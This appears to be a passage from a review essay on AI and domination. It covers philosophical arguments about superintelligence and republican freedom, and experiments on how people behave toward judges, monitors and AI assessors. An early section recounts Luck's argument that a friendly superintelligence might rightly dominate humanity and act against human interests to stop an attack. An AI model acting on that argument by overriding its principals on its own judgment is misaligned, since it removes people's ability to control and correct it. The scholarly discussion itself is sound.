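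Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument as three premises: we should want to be free; if so, we should not want anything to dominate us; and if so, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck then applies the argument to God. A perfectly good God could also interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal, so by the same reasoning we should not want God to exist. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject at least one of the premises.

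Luck argues that a future in which an AI dominates people can be better than one in which it doesn't. In Luck's story, humanity uses a friendly AI's inventions to transform itself, grows decadent, and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might become a rival. Humanity then destroys or dominates all other sentient life unless the AI is able to act against human interests and stop the attack. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents need the power to dominate their children in order to care for them adequately. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stopping us for the right reasons, but isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to do this.

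The story supports an AI that protects third parties from an atrocity, but gives much less support to one that decides who gets a job or how much a driver earns, because nobody needs protecting from the applicant or the driver. Luck also accepts that the AI would dominate people, so the reply doesn't challenge Sparrow's predictions about how they would behave. The comparison with God may even support those predictions, since many believers try to please a God they consider perfectly good.

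### Systems already in use

AI could dominate people without being superintelligent. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) argues that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media already threaten republican liberty. *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2025) extends the argument to AI used in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration, and concludes that all citizens of modern digital societies are dominated.

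Maas argues that people need these services to exercise their basic liberties, that the services increasingly rely on AI, and that nobody can effectively hold the AI to account. A patient who is wrongly refused treatment, for example, may be unable to find work. Maas doesn't think explaining the system's decisions would be enough, and compares a system that explains itself to a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them. The dictator becomes easier to understand, but nothing forces him to serve their interests. Maas thinks people need regulation that gives them "participation teeth", or legal means to make developers and deployers act on what people say.

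The dictator's subjects could at least plan around him. Publishing a pay formula might likewise help drivers plan while leaving them just as dominated. Maas's conclusion about all citizens is harder to accept without further evidence, because it depends on how well courts and regulators check these systems, which varies by country and service.

### The AI or the company behind it

Maas counts a system's developers and deployers as part of the "AI system", but this leaves open which of them dominates. Maas's dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, specifies that the developers dominate the people who use the system or are subject to it.

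Pettit's theory allows non-human agents to dominate people. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve some goal as circumstances change, guided by its representations of those circumstances. A pricing model that kept enough drivers on the road as demand rose and fell might meet this test, though a fixed rate per mile does not.

The requirement that dominators know their power is harder to meet. The pricing model may predict very accurately which offers a driver will refuse, but it probably contains nothing that amounts to knowing it could ruin him. The case is less clear for a language model that a firm has put in charge of staff. It could correctly state that it can dismiss someone and take this into account in its plans. Whether it therefore knows its power depends on whether knowledge takes more than having and using information. Pettit wrote the condition with people and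 groups in mind, and it doesn't settle this question. Sparrow's superintelligence would presumably meet the condition, since an AI that can outwit every attempt to restrain it must have some grasp of what it can do.

In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) repeats that only natural individuals can be one another's inferiors or superiors. On his view, a worker can't be inferior to an AI or a company, but can be inferior to the particular people who run the company, much as a slave owned collectively by a family is inferior to each member of the family.

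For most systems now in use, the company is a more convincing dominator than its software. It is an agent by Pettit's definition, and it knows that it can change the pay formula or close an account. Even if it doesn't understand why the software made a particular decision, it has power over workers because it can alter or overrule the software when it chooses. The company's control doesn't protect workers, who need some control of their own, such as a right of appeal to someone outside the company. On this account, Khurram is right to hold Uber responsible for what its algorithm does.

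However, workers respond to what they believe, and the two theories suggest different things to look for, although neither philosopher offers them as predictions. Suppose a human supervisor and an AI system have the same power to penalise a worker, and the worker is equally likely to win an appeal against either. If people's fear and deference follow the reasons Pettit describes, the worker should be about as careful with one as with the other. If people instead mind ranking below another person, the worker might work just as hard to avoid the AI's penalties, but should resent them less than the supervisor's and feel less need to seem grateful when the AI is lenient.

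## Experiments on people who depend on other people

Since at least 1950, social psychologists have studied how depending on another person affects people. Typically they make a participant's prize or pay depend on someone else's work or judgement, then record what the participant notices, believes or does. The two are usually strangers, and the experiments provide more evidence about how subordinates see a superior than about the fear and deference that Pettit expects.

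### Studying the person in charge

Neuberg and Fiske (1987), in *Motivational Influences on Impression Formation*, told participants that they would meet a young man who had been in hospital with schizophrenia, and gave them a written profile or a videotape of him. Participants who depended on him for the outcome of a short task spent longer on the details about him than the others did, and judged him more by those details and less by his diagnosis. When participants had only the diagnosis, dependence made no difference. The third experiment replaced dependence with the goal of forming an accurate impression, which had much the same effect. Neuberg and Fiske concluded that dependence probably works by making people want to be accurate. The results fit this explanation, but dependence and the goal of accuracy could also produce the same effect separately.

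Fiske developed the idea into a theory of power in *Controlling other people* (1993). People without power attend closely to those who control their outcomes, to predict what the powerful will do and gain some control over it. The powerful attend less to people below them. They don't need to watch them closely, they often have too much else to think about, and those with a strong need for dominance may not want to.

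If Fiske is right, subordinates have a motive to become good at predicting their superiors. But paying attention isn't enough, since an employee could study a manager all year and still be wrong about who will be promoted.

### Needing a partner, or facing a judge

What people depend on a powerful person for seems to affect how accurately they judge that person. *Motivated impressions of a powerholder* (Stevens and Fiske, 2000) found that task dependence made people process information about a powerful person more accurately, while evaluation dependence made them see the person too favourably. *The impression formation processes of asymmetrically dependent individuals* (Stevens, 1993), a master's thesis supervised by Fiske, describes an experiment on each kind of dependence in detail.

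For the experiment on task dependence, Stevens recruited 92 psychology students and analysed data from 77. Ten of the 15 excluded students had spent unusually long on the material. Each student expected to invent educational games with wind-up toys, first alone and then with a partner, but the partner did not exist. In one group, students could win $50 for the ideas they had alone, so they did not depend on the partner. In another, they could win it only for the joint work, while the partner had supposedly already received a flat $10 and had nothing to gain. In the third, both people could win prizes for the joint work, so each depended on the other.

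The students saw test scores that made the partner look either competent or incompetent. They then read aloud ten sentences that the partner had supposedly written, five suggesting competence and five suggesting incompetence, and commented on each into a tape recorder. Stevens timed them and counted how often they explained a sentence away by disagreeing with it or making an excuse for it.

| Student's position | Seconds on five sentences that contradicted the scores | Seconds on five that fitted the scores | Times explained away, per five sentences |
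|---|---|---|---|
| Did not depend on partner | 74.2 | 79.0 | 2.36 |
| Depended on partner, who did not depend on them | 77.0 | 76.5 | 1.13 |
| Each depended on the other | 77.8 | 74.9 | 2.06 |

Students who depended on a partner with nothing at stake divided their time evenly and explained away the least. Stevens reasoned that these students could not influence the partner, so the most they could gain was knowing what to expect. The differences in time are slight, about three seconds over five sentences, but the difference in how much students explained away is more striking.

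"Accuracy" here means taking in all the information and accepting it as given. The partner was invented, so Stevens could not compare the students' impressions with a real person, and the students did not have to predict what the partner would do. The closest thing to a right answer was that the sentences were inconsistent, since they were designed to contradict one another. Students in the one-sided position tended to rate the sentences as less consistent than the other students did, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

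For the experiment on evaluation dependence, Stevens recruited 53 students and analysed data from 45. The students expected to discuss their ideas with another student, again fictitious, and could win $20 for the most creative ones. In one group the other student would award the prizes, and in the other a research supervisor would, so all the students expected to be judged but only the first group read about the person judging them. They read a note in which the other student either sounded fairly confident about the coming discussion or admitted to having done badly as a teaching assistant. They then read ten comments from a teaching evaluation, half of them unflattering, such as a complaint about sloppy and illegible handwriting.

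Students who were reading about their own judge explained away an average of 3.7 of the five unflattering comments, compared with 1.4 in the other group. They also misjudged the unconfident version of the note. When Stevens asked how well its writer expected to do, they gave an average answer of 6 out of 9, while students the writer had no power over gave 3.6. The two groups gave similar answers about the confident version.

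The experimenter had assured the students that their comments were anonymous, especially to the other student. The students therefore had no obvious reason to flatter, and may have believed the excuses they made.

Drivers and couriers depend on an app for both jobs and ratings. Needing jobs might encourage them to see the app accurately, while being rated might encourage them to see it too favourably. Stevens's two experiments can't show which effect would be stronger, because they used different tasks, prizes and materials.

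### Why people think well of a judge

Pepitone had already found this favourable bias in 1950, in an experiment that made people dependent on a panel of three judges. The participants overestimated how much the harshest judge liked them and underestimated that judge's influence on the panel. Stevens (1995) describes this study in the doctoral dissertation *Hurdles for the powerless* and gives two reasons for the bias.

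People may give up on seeing a powerful person accurately when accuracy seems useless. Someone awaiting a verdict may do well and still lose, because the judge makes all the decisions. Someone who will work with a powerful partner has more reason to be accurate, because they will do some of the work themselves and can use what they know about the partner.

The other reason is self-esteem. A verdict can feel like a measure of a person's worth, which makes it more threatening than a lost prize. People who think the judge is competent can expect a fair hearing and, if they also think well of their own work, a good result. The students in the 1993 experiments had particular reason to be confident in their work, because the experimenter had praised them all for a warm-up task. Stevens suspected that people who expected to fail might prefer an incompetent judge, whose verdict they could dismiss.

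In the dissertation, Stevens tested the self-esteem explanation on 117 students and included 111 of them in the analysis. The procedure was much the same as before, with $50 prizes and a promise that students would hear their evaluation before they left. Stevens measured their self-esteem at the start and again after they had commented on the judge, and asked how jittery, shaky or nervous they felt.

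Students facing the judge they read about again explained away more comments, 3.5 out of ten compared with 2.0 for the other students. Their particular leniency towards unflattering comments was weaker than before and narrowly missed statistical significance. They did not rate a poor judge's character more highly than the other students did, they were no more anxious, and their self-esteem had not suffered more. Students with low self-esteem showed no preference for an incompetent judge.

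The excuses therefore appeared twice, but the self-esteem explanation has little support. Students in the two groups also reported similar control over the outcome, which is a problem for both explanations because each depends on a loss of control. Stevens suspected that answering questionnaires about their mood and good qualities had reassured students before they reached the final ratings, and proposed testing this by giving those questions to only half the participants in a later study.

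### Trying to win favour

Ingratiation is conduct meant to win the favour of someone who controls one's outcomes. Unlike privately making excuses for a judge, it might change the verdict. Edward Jones and colleagues ran the classic experiments on it in the 1960s. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, cite this work for the finding that people use flattery, self-promotion and modesty to make themselves more attractive to deal with. Both superiors and subordinates do this more than equals do. Schaerer and colleagues suggest that unequal relationships make people think about what they can get from each other. For example, a manager may want effort and loyalty from an employee who wants a raise.

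The more someone depends on a superior, the more they stand to gain from being liked, but the more obvious their motive for flattery becomes. Psychologists call this the ingratiator's dilemma. If an employee praises the boss's speech the day before the boss decides on bonuses, the boss has good reason to doubt the praise. The employee may do better with something less conspicuous, such as agreeing on the things the boss cares about while disagreeing on a few that don't matter.

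Subordinates may also go along with the person in charge. Schaerer and colleagues describe an experiment in which one member of each pair had the power to divide $10 between them. The pair's joint decisions tended to be closer to what the person with the money had first wanted. This may be deference, but the person with the money may also have pushed harder.

### Holding on to a plan

Monitoring a superior may leave people with less attention for their work. *Lacking power impairs executive functions* (Smith, Jostmann and colleagues, 2008) describes four experiments that tested whether powerlessness weakens executive functions, the mental processes people use to control their attention and pursue goals.

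*Lacking power diminishes cognitive function* (Bownds, 2008) describes the first experiment, which involved 101 Dutch university students. Each learned that they would be a superior or a subordinate in a computer task, and that the superior would direct and evaluate the subordinate. Before the joint task began, they watched a series of letters and had to say whether each matched the one two places earlier, which required them to keep updating what they held in memory. The subordinates made more errors. *Feeling powerless impairs higher mental abilities* (Yong, 2008) notes that they may have been preoccupied with the coming evaluation, which would determine their pay, whereas the superiors would get a fixed sum.

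The next experiment, which had no superiors or subordinates, used priming, a technique that aims to put an idea in people's minds without their noticing. Participants unscrambled sentences containing words such as "obey" or "authority", then took a Stroop test, in which they had to name the colour of a word's ink and ignore its meaning. People primed with powerlessness made more errors when the meaning and the ink colour conflicted, as when "blue" appeared in red.

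The third test measured planning. The low-power group wrote about a time when someone had power over them, and the high-power group wrote about a time when they had power over someone else. Both groups then tried the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Players often have to move a disc away from its final place first, so a move that looks like progress can be a mistake. The low-power group needed more moves than the high-power group. Participants with and without power reported similar effort and motivation in questionnaires after the tests.

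Smith and colleagues concluded from the fourth experiment that the cause was goal neglect, in which people understand what they are supposed to do but fail to keep it in mind during the task. For example, someone taking a Stroop test may read out the word even though they know they should name the ink's colour.

Yin and Smith (2020), in *Power and cognitive functioning*, offer two explanations for why this might happen. One is that subordinates must stay vigilant. Because a superior may change the goal at any time, they can't safely ignore details that seem irrelevant now. The other is that powerful people need others less, feel more socially distant from them and think in more general terms, which may help them keep the main goal in view. If vigilance is the cause, a superior who gives clear instructions and keeps to them should do less damage than one who keeps changing them, even if both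 have the same power to punish.

The Tower of Hanoi is also a limited test of planning. Its rules are fixed and all the pieces are visible, whereas a driver planning a week's income under dynamic pay doesn't know what the next job will be worth. The participants who did the puzzle were remembering a time when they lacked power, but nobody controlled anything they needed during the experiment. It therefore tested the effect of feeling powerless more than the effect of outcome dependence.

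### What survives replication

Later research has cast doubt on many findings about power, partly because of how psychologists designed the studies. Schaerer and colleagues reviewed 399 studies and found that 64 per cent compared people high in power with people low in power and had no neutral group. If subordinates score worse than superiors in such a study, researchers can't tell whether powerlessness hurt the subordinates or power helped the superiors. Only 71 of the studies compared low power with a neutral condition.

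The same ambiguity affects how psychologists describe the research on executive functions. In 2008 Smith and colleagues wrote that lacking power impairs executive functions, but in 2020 Yin and Smith wrote, partly on the same evidence, that having power improves them. The difference matters for someone whose boss has just been replaced by an app, because if the effect comes from having power, a person who never had any would not lose executive function.

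Attempts to repeat other experiments on power have often failed. An earlier study found that remembering a time of power made people much better at golf. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) tried to reproduce this with 603 people, using golf putting and online tests of motor skill. The original golf and darts experiments implied that feeling powerful would raise an average performer to the 76th percentile. The new ones implied a rise only to the 54th, and possibly no rise at all. A further experiment, in which 90 students made words from scrambled letters, also found no clear benefit. These results are evidence against the idea that power improves performance, but all the experiments compared power with a neutral condition, so they provide little evidence about whether powerlessness harms it.

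Evidence that power makes people worse at seeing things from another's point of view has also weakened. This effect would fit Fiske's theory, in which powerful people pay less attention to those who depend on them than the reverse. FORRT's replication database entry, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, reports that the large Many Labs 3 project found no evidence for the effect. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, got mixed results from three samples. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.33, where 1 means no effect.

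Some of these failures may reflect weak methods of making people feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three studies meant to test whether people who feel powerless worry more about their reputation, which would give them a reason to try to please others. In the first two, neither written memories nor word puzzles reliably changed how powerful people felt, so those studies couldn't properly test the idea. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), who use the memory method themselves, defend it in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, arguing that its effects depend on how easily people can recall a suitable episode. If so, a replication could fail because participants struggled to think of one, but the method would also be a poor substitute for having a boss.

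These problems most affect the Stroop and Tower of Hanoi results, which relied on word puzzles and memories. The failed replications did not repeat those tests, so they weaken the case for an effect on planning but don't refute it. Smith and colleagues' first experiment is closer to real dependence, because the subordinates expected another person to set their pay, but it doesn't separate low power from worry about the evaluation. Stevens's experiments also gave people a real reason to care about someone else's decision, and included comparison groups who did not depend on that person. The tendency to make excuses for a judge appeared in both experiments that tested it against such a group, but these experiments came from the same laboratory and used nearly the same materials.

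### What may not carry over to software

The students in Stevens's experiments learned whether someone was disciplined, vague or prone to nitpicking. People have practice predicting behaviour from such traits. For example, a subordinate who knows that the boss is irritable before lunch can ask for leave in the afternoon. But knowing what people are like doesn't reveal how a pricing algorithm weighs distance against demand. The algorithm may be more consistent than a boss, but if its operator changes the rules without notice, a worker has as much reason to be vigilant as one with an unpredictable manager.

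Stevens pointed out that people may be able to influence a powerful partner, which makes it worth knowing the partner well. A human superior may enjoy praise, feel sorry for someone or return a favour. But a courier who takes a bad job at midnight earns no goodwill from software that records only acceptances and refusals. The software also has no suspicions about the courier's motives, so the ingratiator's dilemma may disappear.

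How people feel about depending on others can also vary with who holds the power. Stevens describes a study by Dépret in which people who depended on members of another group felt less in control, and more jittery, unhappy and angry, than people who depended on members of their own group. Workers might react to an AI system as they would to an outsider, or they might find its judgments less personal and so less hurtful. They may also present themselves differently to suit what they think an AI values, a tendency known as the AI assessment effect.

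## Experiments on people who think an AI is assessing them

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies of the AI assessment effect, with 13,342 participants. The studies found that people who think an AI is assessing them tend to assume it gives more weight to analytical ability than to intuition or emotion. They then stress their analytical side and play down their intuition and emotions.

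### Describing oneself to an AI

In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Half read that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and half read that a person would. Neither group was told what the task was. They then rated analytical statements such as "I would figure things out logically" and intuitive ones such as "I would go by what felt good to me" on a scale from 1 to 7. The AI group averaged 6.00 on the analytical statements, compared with 5.59 for the human group. On the intuitive statements, the AI group averaged 4.20 and the human group 4.82. The analytical difference is 0.44 standard deviations, enough to put an average member of the AI group above roughly two-thirds of the human group.

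In four similar experiments, the differences ranged from 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. In a sample matched to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, the difference was 0.30, and knowing more about AI had no clear effect on how participants responded.

Any assessor might prompt people to seem analytical, so another study added a group who described their approach without an assessor. That group averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. Having any assessor therefore accounts for 0.18 points of the rise, and having an AI rather than a human accounts for another 0.25. Participants answered again at least four days later, some for a different assessor. Those who switched averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human.

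Shifts of this size could affect who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who wants people scoring above 6 on the analytical scale, and calculated that 27 per cent of participants would qualify only if an AI assessed them. Other cutoffs gave similar patterns. The figure is high partly because the cutoff is close to the average, so a small change in score moves many people across it. Some people might also cross it by answering a little differently on another day. An employer with a fixed number of places would probably rank applicants. If they all exaggerated by the same amount, the same people would get in, so the harm depends on how much the exaggeration varies between applicants.

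In a later study, 1,789 people tried to win a place in a real pool of research participants by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, in the order that best described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed, and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median total was 18 for people with a human assessor and 16 for people with an algorithmic one. That difference is equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up past two intuitive ones.

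Goergen and colleagues also tested this on Upwork, a freelancing platform, where they advertised the same event-planning job with either an AI or a human assessor. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average was 4.41 among applicants for the job with the AI assessor and 4.02 among applicants for the job with the human assessor. The researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment, and most of the 1,861 freelancers they invited didn't apply, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

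A survey with the hiring-software company Equalture covered 1,421 job applicants who had played its assessment games. The company had not told them whether a person or an algorithm would judge them. Applicants who more strongly suspected an algorithm reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12. The question covered how much they had adjusted their behaviour, not how they had changed it.

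### The belief behind the effect

If people present themselves as analytical because they think an AI rewards it, they should stop when they no longer think so. Goergen and colleagues tested this with the ranking task. Some participants facing an algorithm first had to write down why their expectations about it might be wrong. Their median was 20, the same as for people with a human assessor, compared with 18 for people who faced the algorithm without this exercise. In another study, the instructions called it "a misjudgment" to think that algorithms can't process emotion and intuition. People who read this ranked their analytical attributes even lower than people with a human assessor did.

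This is good evidence that the belief causes the behaviour, though telling people that an algorithm may value intuition comes close to telling them how to answer. The writing exercise also led people to drop out. In the first of these two studies, 196 people left the group that had to do it, compared with 27 and 28 in the other groups. Those who stayed may have been more willing to follow a hint.

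Adding a human to the process weakened the effect. When participants read that an AI would handle the early stages and a person would make the final decision, their median was 19, between 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a person alone.

Goergen and colleagues didn't test whether seeming analytical helps, and they warn that it may not, since AI systems are getting better at interpreting emotion. A nurse, for example, might hide her warmth to do well with software that actually rates warmth highly. In the ranking study, the shift did not depend on how much analysis or intuition participants thought the position required, so they seem to have adapted more to the assessor than to the job.

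### Working for an AI judge

An AI judge might change people's work as well as their self-descriptions. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested the effect on work in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. They paid 208 people $8 each to write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent for its picture. Participants knew whether ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge their captions, and that the captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Captions competed only with others that had the same kind of judge, so it didn't matter whether people expected an AI to be a generous marker.

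People with the AI judge wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, in less time, 85 seconds compared with 94. Among captions of equal length, theirs were worse by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations, whether PhD students or an AI model graded them. People may have believed that software gives longer captions higher grades, or cared less about impressing it. Participants in one of Goergen and colleagues' studies also said they would put less effort into a task for an AI. The longer captions didn't necessarily cost anyone money, because length itself may have raised the grades.

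Participants were nearly twice as likely to use outside help when the judge was an AI, an increase of 9.7 percentage points. Almog and colleagues detected this help mainly from pasted text. Captions written with help tended to be better, so the help doesn't explain the lower quality. Some people may use a chatbot because they expect an AI judge to rate chatbot writing highly. People may also feel freer to take shortcuts when no human will read what they submit, and Almog and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the presence of humans deters dishonesty.

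### Working under an AI monitor

An employer can also use software to watch people while they work. In two experiments in Schlund and Zitek (2024), *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, groups of students met on Zoom to invent themes for a theme park, and then each student invented attractions for it alone. Their monitor was either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", a Zoom account the researchers had created. Three minutes into the group task, the monitor told them they weren't coming up with enough ideas.

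| | First experiment (157 students): AI | First experiment: human | Second experiment (117 students): AI | Second experiment: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Average number of ideas produced alone | 6.07 | 8.37 | 6.18 | 7.74 |

In the first experiment, the research assistant joined the call to deliver the message aloud, while the AI feed was present throughout and sent it in writing. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in the second experiment. Students under the AI still felt less autonomous, scoring 3.91 out of 7 compared with 4.61 for those under the research assistant.

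Schlund and Zitek interpret both the complaints and the lower output as resistance. However, students may have been too polite to criticise a research assistant, or may have made excuses for one, as Stevens's students did for a human judge. The lower output might also be a protest, or students might just have been too tense to think. One complained that the AI made the situation "just more stressful and less creative". In the second experiment, lower autonomy accounted statistically for the extra criticism but not for the lower output, which makes protest a less likely explanation for the output.

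People resented the AI more than they resented human assessors, though they should have resented it less if, as Kolodny's theory might suggest, they mainly minded being ranked below another person. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect a human to understand what they meant and make allowances, but feel they must behave in ways that software can't misread. A student who took exams under automated monitoring said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, similarly argue that loss of context shapes how online crowdworkers respond to surveillance.

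Schlund and Zitek also asked 107 people to recall a time when an AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. They remembered having less autonomy under the AI and a stronger wish to criticise, game or avoid the monitoring. The two occasions may have differed in many other ways, such as how much was at stake.

In the last experiment, 814 people imagined selling products by phone for a company that analysed some of their calls. When the analysis was meant to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under an algorithm (2.49) than under a human (2.85). They were also slightly more inclined to quit under the algorithm, but that difference could be due to chance. When the analysis was meant to give them feedback for their own development, expected autonomy rose to 3.18 under the algorithm and 3.03 under the human, and neither autonomy nor the intention to quit differed clearly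 between the two. Presenting the monitoring as help made much more difference under the algorithm. However, participants only imagined the job and had no reason to doubt what the company told them.

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports an apparently opposite result. Across five experiments, people accepted tracking more readily from technology alone than from humans, because they worried less about negative judgement. The purpose of the monitoring may also explain this result. People tracked by software that only gives them information avoid another person's opinion, but if the software also decides their pay or grade, they have to worry about what it will misinterpret.

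### Training an AI to be fair

People may also change their behaviour to influence what an AI learns. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this in five experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Some participants were told that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. They refused unfair offers more often than participants who were told nothing about training, whether or not they stood to benefit from the AI they trained.

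*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), by the same researchers, describes two such experiments in more detail. Participants accepted or refused 24 offers of between $1 and $6 from a $10 pot, half made by an AI and half by other people. In the first experiment, participants who were training an AI they expected to face in a later session refused offers of $3 or less more often than the control group. In the second, participants training an AI that only other people would face refused unfair offers about as often as those training one they would face themselves. Whether an offer came from an AI or a human made no clear difference.

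The trainers gave up money to change how the system would behave, not to please it. The courier who refuses a £5 job in the hope of better offers does the same, but some of the trainers had nothing to gain.

It is less clear how deliberately participants did this. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman and colleagues had people train an AI to respond to offers. Some participants would later make offers to the AI themselves. Accepting low offers during training would have earned these participants money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them. They refused unfair offers anyway, which suggests they relied more on intuition than calculation. Kool warns in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The researchers didn't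 ask about motives in the 2024 experiments. In the 2023 experiments, the trainers also saw a picture of a webcam in every round and the control group did not, so some trainers may have refused unfair offers because they felt watched.

Participants in the 2024 experiments could later play again, knowing that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still refused unfair offers more often than those who had not. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. People could therefore keep behaviour they adopted because of an AI system after the reason for it has gone.

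### Interviews with an AI

Real job applicants have more to lose than these participants did. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The experiment covered 67,056 eligible applicants, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment. The main comparison covered the 53,660 who had no choice. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get a job offer than those interviewed by a recruiter. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, nearly four in five of those with a choice picked the AI, possibly for convenience.

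Talking to an AI evidently didn't ruin these applicants' chances. But human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every decision, so applicants still had to impress a person. The AI may also have been better at drawing out relevant information, which would increase offers even if applicants behaved the same way.

Some applicants drop out when asked to do an automated interview. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different procedures. Asking applicants to record answers with no interviewer present cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points compared with asking for no interview. A live online interview cut it by 17 points, though that group had only 94 applicants. Recorded interviews also deterred the best-qualified applicants, and women more than men. A separate experiment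 with over 600 people suggested that applicants were put off because they thought recorded interviews were less fair and assumed that the employer invited more candidates to them. The 45-point drop combines recordings intended for an AI judge with recordings intended for human judges, so it measures a reaction to the format more than to AI.

The study by Avery and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt the belief that AI overlooks emotion and intuition. The commercial AI tool's scores generally predicted applicants' career outcomes a year later at least twice as well as recruiters' scores did. The researchers think the tool may detect soft skills that people miss. If so, applicants who try to look purely analytical may be hiding qualities that would have raised their scores.

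The interviewer's design may matter too. Goergen and colleagues cite work by Suen and Hung in which faking could increase or decrease depending on the AI interface and the combination of human and AI interviewing. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) describes a simulated interview with an AI avatar that responds in real time, and varies whether the avatar's race and sex match the participant's. Every participant faces an AI, so the experiment can't show how AI and human interviewers compare.

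### When more is at stake

Most participants in these experiments had little to lose. Some were imagining being assessed for a job or a college place, and others were competing for a $1 bonus. In the 2023 ultimatum games, refusing a $3 offer cost 15 cents if the researchers drew that round out of the 24 for payment, or less than a cent on average. Participants could also leave easily, unlike a driver who relies on an app for work and has loans to repay. Nearly 200 people quit when Goergen and colleagues asked them to write down a few reasons.

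Higher stakes would probably lead more people to try to please an AI, because a larger prize justifies more effort, and fewer people to refuse unfair offers. Goergen and colleagues found hints of the first effect, which was stronger among unemployed people and people who feared negative evaluation, but neither result was statistically clear. On the second, Treiman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted more unfair offers when more money was at stake, and they suggest that acting fairly may have cost participants little in their own games because the sums were tiny. The students who produced fewer ideas under an AI monitor lost nothing by doing so, but a worker with a quota might force out more ideas and find the job more stressful.

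The people in these experiments also had little chance to learn from the assessor's decisions. Their behaviour shows people's first assumptions about an AI, so the findings are more relevant to someone filling in a single application than to someone who has worked under the same algorithm for years. A freelancer who has watched their scores change and compared notes with others may have replaced those assumptions with a more accurate theory, or with one that is only more elaborate.

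## Experiments on AI systems that predict, instruct or allocate

People who expect an AI to assess them can still hope to change the result. People have less influence when a company acts on a prediction its software has already made, or has the software set rules or allocate work. Researchers have tested how people respond in each of these cases, and some experiments compared the AI with a human in the same role.

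### Giving up a certain dollar

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people. In the main task, participants could take both Box A and Box B, or Box B alone. Box A always held $1. Participants read that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the system had predicted that they would take it alone, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants didn't know the prediction when they chose, and they read in the instructions that nothing they did could change what was in the box.

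| | AI predicted Box B alone | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Box B alone | $3 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking Box B alone, whatever Box B holds. Since no choice could change the AI's decision, formal models of strategic classification would predict that everyone takes both.

In the first experiment, 41 of 100 participants took Box B alone. Another 100 people faced the same payoffs but read that a random picker wheel had determined what was in the box, and 26 of them took Box B alone. The AI appeared on screen as a robot whose eyes followed the participant's cursor, which might have made it seem unusually perceptive.

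The second experiment, with 601 people, suggests that the robot wasn't needed. When the instructions only mentioned an "AI system", 45 per cent of participants took Box B alone. Another group first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitudes to luck and regret, and was instructed to finish by describing their personality and claiming to know what they would do next. In this group, 42 per cent took Box B alone, so the conversation did not increase the share. With a random generator in place of the AI, the figure was 15.3 per cent, whether or not participants had tried the generator beforehand.

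No AI made predictions in these experiments. In the first, the researchers set the prediction to "Box B alone" for everyone in the AI group, so those who gave up the dollar received $3 and those who kept it received $4.

Across both experiments, about 43 per cent of people in the AI groups gave up the dollar. Compared with everyone taking both boxes, this would cut the groups' earnings by 10.7 per cent if the AI always predicted that people would take only Box B, and by 42.9 per cent if it always predicted that they would take both. The AI didn't cause the whole loss, because some people in the random groups also gave up the dollar.

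### Whether the odds explain the choice

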